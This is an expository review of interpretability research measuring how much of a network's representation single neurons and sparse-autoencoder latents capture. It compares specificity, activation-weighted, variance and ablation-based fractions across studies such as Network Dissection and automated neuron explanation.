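# How much of a neural network's representation is captured by strongly activating single features

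## What counts as a feature, and a fraction of what

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and these lists are the network's internal representation of the input. Interpretability research tries to explain the numbers in terms people can understand. A common method is to take a single number in the list, collect the inputs that give it the highest values, and name it after what those inputs have in common, such as a curve, a dog's snout, or text in Arabic script. The names are often convincing, but they may account for only part of the representation, because the same number also takes smaller values on other inputs, and because a layer may hold information that no single number represents.

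Researchers use at least five different fractions to measure how much of a network's representation is captured by strongly activating single features. For a single neuron, these fractions can differ by a factor of almost twenty.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

The numbers that a layer computes for one input form its activation vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. In an image network, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is the grid of values one detector produces across the image. Researchers often reduce this grid to its mean or maximum. Many layers end in a ReLU function, which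 replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron in such a layer fires when its value is above zero, and its activation range runs from just above zero to the highest value it reaches over a dataset.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Each neuron is itself a direction, with weight one on its own coordinate and zero on the rest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that in some layers there is no reason to prefer these directions to any others. If a layer's output is multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow are multiplied by its inverse, the network still computes the same function, even though the coordinates have changed. This argument holds for the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. It fails where ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and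 the paper reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of that kind. There, ReLU encourages meaningful directions to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. If a person can recognise and name that property, it is a concept. Published usage is looser. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as a feature, which seems wrong. The second, a property humans understand, would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has found but no chemist has named. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026)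 uses "feature" for any concept or relation that a study tries to measure or manipulate inside a model. None of these definitions produces a list of all the features in a given network, so nobody can report what share of them a method has found, and every published percentage is a fraction of something else.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to treat each neuron as a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classification network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They generated images that excite the neuron, and these contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which ruled out some subtle quality shared by all three.

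One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each vector's dot product is 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others. If only red is present, taking the dot product with each colour's vector and then applying ReLU gives 1 for red and 0 for green and blue, so nothing is lost. If red and green are both present, each reduces the other's reading to 1/2. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works when few features are active at once. An *n*-dimensional space holds only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The case that matters in practice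 has far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can distinguish the two.

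Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but distinct, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a toy calculation. The example has a single on-off neuron and four features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each is followed by a different token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, *p* is 1 in a quarter of cases and 1/3 in the rest, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, *p* is always 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even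 though there is no superposition. A method that undoes superposition may thus leave some polysemanticity in place.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If features outnumber neurons, the useful directions have to come from somewhere other than the coordinates. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of one layer of a larger model. It rebuilds each vector from a few active directions out of a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use an encoder that amounts, in simpler notation, to

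$$z_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

and a decoder that amounts to

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{m} + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

**x** is the activation vector and **x̂** is its reconstruction. The *F* learned units are called latents. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of **x** with the latent's row of weights, **e**ᵢ, adds a bias *b*ᵢ, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives the latent's activation, *z*ᵢ. The decoder multiplies each *z*ᵢ by the latent's column of weights, **d**ᵢ, which is the latent's direction in activation space. It then adds these products and a constant vector **m** to get **x̂**.

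Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

$$|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(z_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + z_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + z_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by *λ*, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The penalty includes the length of the decoder column because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match, without changing the reconstruction. When *F* is larger than the number of dimensions, infinitely many combinations of the *F* directions add up to the same vector, so the problem would have no unique solution without the penalty. Requiring that only a few directions be active narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Bricken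 and colleagues preferred the cruder autoencoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

The loss has no term for human concepts or for what the larger model goes on to do, so whether a latent means anything and whether it affects the output have to be checked after training. Templeton and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues, call the latents "features", which assumes they are meaningful. Here, a latent is a candidate feature, and "unit" refers to both neurons and latents.

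### Five fractions

The most familiar figure is the share of units that match a concept, as judged by a person or a model. Every unit counts equally, whether it fires on half of all tokens or one in a million. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but researchers choose the number of autoencoder latents. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. The count also omits any features the autoencoder failed to learn. Anthropic researcher Chris Olah speculated in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the vast majority of features might be too rare for current autoencoders to pick out, though these would be less important individually.

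A unit's specificity is the share of inputs activating it that contain the concept. Its sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it is active. A unit that fired only on Arabic script but missed nine in ten Arabic tokens would have perfect specificity, yet it would capture little of what the network represents about Arabic. Both measures depend on the cut-off for "active". Counting anything above zero includes many weak activations that a higher cut-off would exclude.

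Instead of counting firings, an activation-weighted measure divides the unit's total activation on inputs with the concept by its total activation on all inputs. *Curve Detectors*, an article co-written by Nick Cammarata about a family of neurons in InceptionV1, argues for a measure of this sort. If a neuron very often fires just above zero, those cases dominate a plain count, though they may matter little to the network. The article multiplies each activation value by how often it occurs and calls the product the contribution to expected value, a rough estimate of how much that part of the range influences later layers. This may still underestimate the influence of high activations, since some networks contain a max-pooling step that passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that, for an entity or an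 all-or-nothing property, activation measures how strongly the model represents the input as being about that thing, so a larger activation need not mean that the input contains more of the property.

The share of a layer's variance is measured over the whole activation vector rather than one unit. It is the fraction of the vectors' scatter around their dataset mean, in squared distance, that a reconstruction from latents reproduces. (The formula appears with the results for whole layers.) The calculation does not depend on whether the latents correspond to concepts. The neurons themselves reproduce every vector perfectly, even if they are polysemantic, so a high share is informative only if the reconstruction uses few directions at a time and those directions are meaningful.

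Finally there is the share of effect on the output. This requires an intervention, usually ablation: set a unit to zero, run the rest of the network, and see what changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, define the impact of neuron *k* on an image *x* with correct label *y* as

$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

The first quantity is the accuracy that the neuron adds on that image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy. The second is the loss that it adds, as a fraction of the total loss. Impact is positive when the neuron helps. They then rank all *N* images in the dataset by how hard they drive the neuron, strongest first, and ask how much of the neuron's total impact comes from the top fraction *β*. With *I*(*r*) for the neuron's impact on the image at rank *r*, that share is

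$$\text{top impact}(\beta) = \frac{|I(1)| + |I(2)| + \dots + |I(\beta N)|}{|I(1)| + |I(2)| + \dots + |I(N)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. Because the measure uses absolute values, it counts harmful effects as well as helpful ones. The ranking uses only activation, so the measure gives the share of impact that comes from strong activations, regardless of what the images show. Measuring the share due to a *concept* would also require labels for that concept. Other studies apply the idea to a whole layer by replacing its activations with their reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

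### One unit, several answers

In an invented example, a unit fires on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 8 on the 50 tokens where its concept is present and 0.5 on the other 950, which are unrelated text.

| | Tokens | Activation on each | Summed activation | Summed squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 50 | 8 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Other text | 950 | 0.5 | 475 | 237.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 875 | 3,437.5 |
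| Concept's share | 5% | | about 46% | about 93% |

The 5% is the probability that the concept is present when the unit fires, which matters to someone who wants to use the unit as a detector. A detector that counted any activation above zero would be wrong 19 times in 20, but raising the cut-off to 1 would leave only the 50 strong firings, where the concept is always present. A specificity figure for a unit like this is therefore close to meaningless without its cut-off.

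The 46% is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from the concept. This is the relevant share if later layers respond in proportion to activation. Bricken and colleagues could make a good case for proportionality in their model because it had a single layer, so each latent's effect on the next-token scores was approximately linear. They acknowledged that for deeper models the case rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

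The 93% is a share of squared size, which is what reconstruction error measures. Suppose the unit is a latent whose direction has length one, and the reconstruction is otherwise exact. Deleting its 950 weak firings would add 237.5 to the total squared error, while deleting its 50 strong ones would add 3,200. Someone who cares only about rebuilding the activation vector could discard the weak firings with little added error. The 93% does not measure how much of the layer the unit accounts for, which could be very little even though the concept accounts for 93% of the unit's share.

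All three figures come from one formula, in which *a*(*x*) is the activation on token *x*, *C* is the set of tokens with the concept, and the sums run over the tokens on which the unit fires:

$$S_p = \frac{\sum_{x\in C} a(x)^p}{\sum_{x} a(x)^p}$$

Setting *p* to 0 counts firings, setting it to 1 sums activations, and setting it to 2 sums squared activations. Here the strong firings are sixteen times as strong as the weak ones, but there are nineteen weak firings for every strong one, so the concept accounts for just under half of the total at *p* = 1 and most of it at *p* = 2.

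Whether this unit counts toward the share of matching units depends on which examples an annotator reads. An annotator who reads the 50 strongest examples will see the concept in every one and name the unit, but one who reads 20 firings drawn at random will see the concept about once and probably call the unit uninterpretable.

The table does not give the share of effect, which cannot be calculated from activations and can only be measured by ablation. If the next layer is unaffected by activations below 1, the concept accounts for the whole effect. If every firing changes the output by the same amount, the concept accounts for 5%.

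### Three claims that travel together

Percentages like these often serve as evidence about how networks store information in general. Three separate claims are in play.

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks store concepts as directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states it as the idea that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to formulate it. On one reading, each feature occupies a single dimension. On another, linearity means that the representation of two features together is the sum of their representations, and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. Olah conceded in *Circuits Updates* that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the two, and said he thought the second was the deeper property.

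The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy" stored along directions that are not perpendicular. A later layer can still read each one perfectly if the direction it uses to read "cat" is perpendicular to the stored direction for "happy", and vice versa.

A different claim is that each direction has one meaning. This could be false even in a network that stores everything linearly, because some directions might carry two unrelated concepts, as a polysemantic neuron does, and others might carry something the network uses but no human has a word for. Specificity, measured at the researcher's chosen cut-off, is evidence about this claim. The share of units that match is also evidence, although a unit nobody can name may still have a single meaning.

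The most ambitious claim is that such directions make up the whole representation. Lee and colleagues use Smith's distinction between a weak form of the hypothesis, in which *some* of a network's features are linear directions, and a strong form, in which *all* of them are. Any clear example supports the weak form and almost nothing could refute it, whereas counterexamples could refute the strong form. One counterexample Lee and colleagues give is that some language models represent the days of the week as positions on a ring, with no single direction for the cycle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* disputes this counterexample, arguing that such rings can also arise when a network compresses features that are one-dimensional to begin with. Critics use the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong form combined with the claim that each direction has one meaning, a position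 that remains disputed.

A long list of well-named latents supports the weak form but is very weak evidence for the strong one, because the list leaves out whatever the method missed. Testing the strong form requires measuring what share of a layer's total variance, and of its total effect on the output, the latents account for. Even these measures need to be considered alongside the other claims, because any vector can be written as a sum of directions. A complete reconstruction is interesting only to the extent that it has few parts and each can be understood without the rest.

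## How many neurons and learned features match a recognisable concept

The share of units that match a concept, the most familiar of the five fractions, depends on how a study defines a match. Some studies compare a unit's firing with labels people gave the inputs. Others check whether a written description predicts when the unit fires, or only whether the inputs that excite it resemble one another. Among the studies below that report a share, the results range from about 12% to about 76% of units. The tests differ so much that this gap is weak evidence about the networks.

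### Matching neurons to labelled regions of images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early automatic method that scores each channel of an image network on how well its strongest activations outline a known concept. It tests 1,197 concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, while textures and scenes have one label per image.

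For each channel *k*, the method records the activation at every position in every image and finds the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, *M*ₖ(*x*). If *L*꜀(*x*) is the part of image *x* labelled with concept *c*, the score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset:

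$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category. A channel counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04 for any concept, and its label is the concept with the highest score.

This cut-off is low. It guarantees only that more than 4% of the pixels in the channel's region lie on the concept (specificity) and that the region covers more than 4% of the concept's pixels (sensitivity). If the two regions have the same total area, a channel passes once about 8% of its region lies on the concept. However, a much higher cut-off would rule out more large concepts, because the 0.5% threshold fixes the size of the channel's region. If a concept fills an eighth of all pixels, a channel can't pass even when every strong firing lands on the concept, because the score would be only about 0.005/0.125,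 or 0.04.

Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network, but the ranking of networks stayed stable. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to measuring the absolute share of neurons that match a concept. Their main results count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues' check against human judgement does give a share of interpretable channels. They used a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images with the patches that most strongly activated a channel and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. A channel counted as interpretable if raters accepted a description that human annotators had written in an earlier study. Bau and colleagues then measured how often raters also accepted the automatic label for these channels.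 The last column below multiplies the share of interpretable channels by the share of those whose automatic label was accepted.

| Layer | Interpretable channels | Share of layer | Automatic label accepted, among interpretable channels | Automatic label accepted, as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% | 35% |
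| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% | 54% |

Both shares are highest in the last layer, where object and part detectors are more common. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and the automatic figures are low there partly because Broden has too few colour and texture concepts to describe most of those channels well. The raters saw only the patches that activated each channel most strongly, so the 76% is the share of channels whose strongest activations people could name. It doesn't measure what those channels respond to at weaker activations.

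Bau and colleagues also tested whether the matches depended on individual channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the fifth layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation is invertible and loses no information, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. If concepts were equally easy to find along any direction, the number should have stayed about the same. The remaining 20% shows how many matches random directions can produce under this cut-off.

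A larger layer can have more matching channels without matching more concepts. When Bau and colleagues widened the fifth layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 channels to 768, the number of matching channels and the number of different concepts they matched both rose. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

### Searching for the best neuron for a concept

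In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 properties of text that can be labelled for each token or passage, including the language of a passage, parts of speech and people's occupations. They studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, they trained a sparse probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from at most *k* neurons in a layer. When *k* is 1, the probe relies on a single neuron.

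They scored each probe on held-out text by its F1, which combines precision *P* (specificity) and recall *R* (sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The probe learns its own cut-off, so a unit can have a high F1 even if it fires weakly many times on unrelated text. Suppose the invented unit from the previous section never misses its concept. Its F1 is about 0.10 if any activation above zero counts, and 1 if the cut-off is 1.

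The choice of negative examples can also change what a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

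This method starts from a list of concepts and measures how well the best neuron for each one performs. It does not show what share of neurons match a concept, because it never examines neurons that no listed concept picks out. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that appeared dedicated to broad properties of context, such as whether a passage is Python code. Many neurons in early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences. Even for the cleanest cases, the researchers thought the available methods could not settle whether a neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept.

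Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, instead searched every pairing of neuron and concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables described emergency-department patients, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. The model has 12 layers with 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in total. For each code, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the code applies. If *q*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of neurons that do at least as well as neuron *i* on code *j*, then

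$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln q_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

A neuron that stood out on one code and ranked last on all the others would have a selectivity of 1. Most neurons did not stand out on any code and were not selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner then took the pair of neuron and code with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks. The pair was statistically significant in two of the tasks.

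High surprisal alone is weak evidence of a match here, because some neuron ranks first for every code, even when the association is weak. In one of the two tasks without a significant result, the chosen neuron had the maximum surprisal but a selectivity of only 0.30. Knauer and Rodner note that selectivity also tends to be higher when the list of codes is shorter.

### Descriptions that predict when a unit fires

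Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed a method that needs no list of concepts. One language model reads a few examples that strongly activate a unit and writes a description (Zhang and Wang, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026). Another model uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on other text, a step often called simulation. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Researchers have to choose a cut-off score to calculate the share of units that match a recognisable concept, and the scores depend on which texts they use for the predictions.

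Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. If it contains neither, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score for predicting whether the latent fires, because "no" is always the right answer. Bills and colleagues asked for a level of activation, with levels set as fractions of the unit's maximum. A weakness of this method is that one extreme value can push nearly all the other activations into the same few levels.

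As an alternative, Zhang and Wang take one example each from the low, middle and high parts of a latent's activation range and have a language model rank the three using only the latent's description. The score is the fraction of rankings that are entirely correct, which would be one in six by guessing. They tested this on 80 synthetic latents by comparing the correct description with one that swapped high and middle activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents with their method, for 67 with scoring by fixed levels, and for at most 22 with tests based only on whether the latent fires.

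They then applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders. They set no cut-off for a pass, so the result is an average. Descriptions produced the right order about 64% of the time for most latents, and 61.8% for the quarter that contributes the largest share of total activation. The gap is small and was not statistically significant for two of the seven autoencoder designs. Zhang and Wang nevertheless argue that weighting latents equally is a mistake, because a few of them contribute a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, although the autoencoders have between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. An average over all latents could hide poor descriptions of those ten.

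Large releases of latents don't necessarily include a count of how many match a recognisable concept. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. For the smallest model alone, one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents at each of three places in each of the 28 layers gives roughly 5.5 million latents. They evaluated the release by how well it rebuilds activations and preserves the model's predictions, and they used selected latents to make the models refuse requests. The reconstruction measures don't test whether any latent has a recognisable meaning, and the refusal experiment concerns only a few latents. The "millions" in the title is therefore best read as the number of latents trained.

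### Tests that need no description

A unit can score poorly because the model that wrote its description did so badly. Researchers can avoid this by asking a judge to recognise the pattern without describing it. In one test on image networks, people see the nine images that excite a neuron most and the nine that excite it least, then choose which of two new images also excites it strongly. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that one such experiment cost $12,000. They built a cheaper version that uses a standard measure of visual similarity to pick whichever new image is more similar to one of the top nine. Its choices matched people's only moderately well, and the match was best on early layers.

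Accuracy on this test was often near its maximum, which made it hard to distinguish neurons by their scores. Accuracy dropped when Klindt and colleagues chose new images that excited the neurons less strongly. A result based on the images that excite a neuron most therefore overstates how well an observer can predict its activation over the rest of its range.

In a similar test, the intruder test, the judge sees several inputs on which a unit fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They counted a latent as firing on an amino acid only if its activation there reached 60% of the latent's maximum. They tested 141 latents that fire fairly rarely. The judge, a language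 model, saw four stretches of protein where the latent fired and one where it didn't, so guessing would give an accuracy of 20%. Seventeen latents, or 12%, reached the pass mark of 50%.

The networks, inputs and judges behind this 12% and AlexNet's 76% all differ, so the gap doesn't show that latents are harder to interpret than neurons. Jedryszek and Crook also chose to look at rarely firing latents after an earlier sample had given a null result. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how much it could write. On 20 latents that they knew to track a single amino acid, it was 17% with a 16-token limit and 97% with a 512-token limit.

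The judge mostly recognised the identity of the amino acid. A simple rule that compared which amino acids the latent fired on was slightly more accurate than the language model and passed 16 of the same 17 latents. Consistent firing on one amino acid is a real pattern, but a judge that relies on it may miss latents that respond to an amino acid's role in the protein.

Similarity scores don't need a judge. Klindt and colleagues average the similarity between a unit's top five images, which gives a score in arbitrary units with no pass mark. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use the whole activation range. They average the similarity of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. They checked the score with 1,000 questions in which people saw the top 16 images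 for each of two units and chose the more uniform set. People agreed with the score 79% of the time. Small differences in the score shouldn't carry much weight, because agreement was only 55.7%, barely better than chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1. It was 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

### Neurons and latents in the same model

Pach and colleagues used their score to compare neurons and latents in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In all five layers they tested, the best neuron scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had neurons. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents in an autoencoder of this size outscored the layer's neurons. This is the clearest evidence that sparsity itself helps, since a larger dictionary can't explain the difference.

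The share of high-scoring latents rose until the autoencoder was four times as wide as the layer, then fell. At the largest width, 64 times that of the layer, scores were lower overall than with no expansion, although the number of high-scoring latents was still growing. A researcher could report the same result as an increase in the number of high-scoring latents or a decrease in their share.

Part of the gap between neurons and latents may come from how the score treats inactive units. Most latents are at zero on most images, so only a few pairs of images affect their scores. CLIP's neurons take a wide range of values, and Pach and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest value becomes zero. An ordinary activation then lies well above zero, so nearly every pair of images affects the neuron's score. A neuron whose highest activations follow a clear pattern could still score close to zero.

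Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, made a similar comparison in language models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B. For each concept in a labelled dataset, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much these sets overlapped. Across four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for neurons, about 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000.

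Overlap counts a unit as shared even if it responds at a different strength to each concept. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured separability, which compares the distribution of a unit's activations under each concept. A score of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. These are the averages over all units in Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
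|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Latents score higher than neurons on every dataset, with the smallest gap on emotions. Some of this advantage may be an artefact of the scoring. A unit scores 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a latent that fires only once in the dataset automatically scores 1. Latents that rarely fire are more common in large, sparse dictionaries.

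Both comparisons also put the neurons at a disadvantage. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, and most of the CLIP coordinates come from the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues argued, there is no particular reason for meaningful directions in a network to line up with such coordinates. The results are good evidence that latents are cleaner than those coordinates, but they don't establish how large the advantage would be over neurons measured after a ReLU, like the channels where Bau and colleagues found many matches.

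### How the count moves

Researchers have to choose a cut-off even when they know all the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studies small artificial networks whose features are known exactly. It divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and calls the neuron monosemantic if the result is above 0.999, a threshold the paper describes as arbitrary. A neuron would fail if other features made up 1% of its summed response. By contrast, a channel can pass Network Dissection's rule even if more than nine tenths of its region lies outside the concept.

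The toy networks contain a distinct group of neurons with a ratio of almost exactly 1, and a slightly looser threshold would still pick them out. Nobody has the full list of features for a real network, so nobody can compute the ratio or check whether such a group exists there.

The number of protein latents that match a recognisable concept depends on the criterion. Of the 141 latents, 17 passed the intruder test and 25 fired on a single kind of amino acid at least half the time. Fourteen met both criteria, so 28 met at least one.

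Testing only strong activations hides a difference among the 17 latents that passed. Seven also activated weakly on many other occurrences of their preferred amino acid. The other ten activated only in particular contexts and covered at most 18% of its occurrences, even when Jedryszek and Crook lowered the cut-off from 60% of the maximum to 30%. One of the ten responds to the amino acid histidine within a three-part motif found in some enzymes. In proteins with the motif, it activated on no other histidine, but it detected only nine of the 23 motifs in the data, a sensitivity of 39% at that cut-off. It would still count as a match in almost any tally of units.

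### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

These disagreements are partly about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies five criteria in current research: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description captures its behaviour, it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or it resists being split into smaller components. The paper argues that these criteria are related but not equivalent, so a unit can meet one and fail another.

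Latent 329 in the protein model, for example, failed the test of coherent inputs because the judge found the intruder only 42% of the time. Yet a separately written description linked it to the places where proteins bind zinc. It was one of four zinc latents that fired on sites already annotated as zinc-binding 6 to 13 times as often as expected, in a comparison limited to the amino acids that typically bind zinc. There is a good case for counting it as a match if the standard is detecting a concept.

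The data also show that the criteria are related. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and a structural property of units called stability, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook use "stability" differently, to mean how closely a latent reappears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Stable latents in their sample were much more likely to pass the intruder test, but all four zinc latents were unstable, so filtering by stability would have discarded them.

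*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, a unit that responds to coherent inputs is not conclusively monosemantic, and some of the other criteria describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Because the researcher chooses the level of detail, even a causal test would not produce a single correct count of monosemantic units.

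Zhang and Wang found two latents in a small Pythia model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations, both raised the score of the same next token, and their effects across prompts were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. A count based on inputs would record two separate units with clear descriptions, although the model may be using something close to one variable.

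## What a unit responds to when it fires weakly and when it fires strongly

A unit whose strongest activations clearly match a concept may respond to something else when it fires weakly. The only way to find out is to examine its whole activation range. A well-documented example is the Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer language model using an autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

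### The Arabic-script latent

Arabic script suits this kind of test because a program can recognise it. Bricken and colleagues scored each token *s* by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s\mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

They then compared the scores with the latent's activations. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

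Only 25% of the unit's weakest firings are on Arabic, but that is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training data, so even these firings carry a lot of information about the script.

The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this latent usually fires only on the last one, while a different latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with whether the token's score was above zero.

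To see how much the weak, off-topic firings matter, Bricken and colleagues used the expected value plot from *Curve Detectors*, an activation-weighted histogram that multiplies the height of each bar by the activation at that bar. They report that most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. Arabic's share of that total is the concept's share from the first section with *p* = 1. This share is almost certainly above 81%, because Arabic is more common among the stronger activations. If Arabic tokens activated the latent four times as strongly as other tokens on average, the share would be about 94%.

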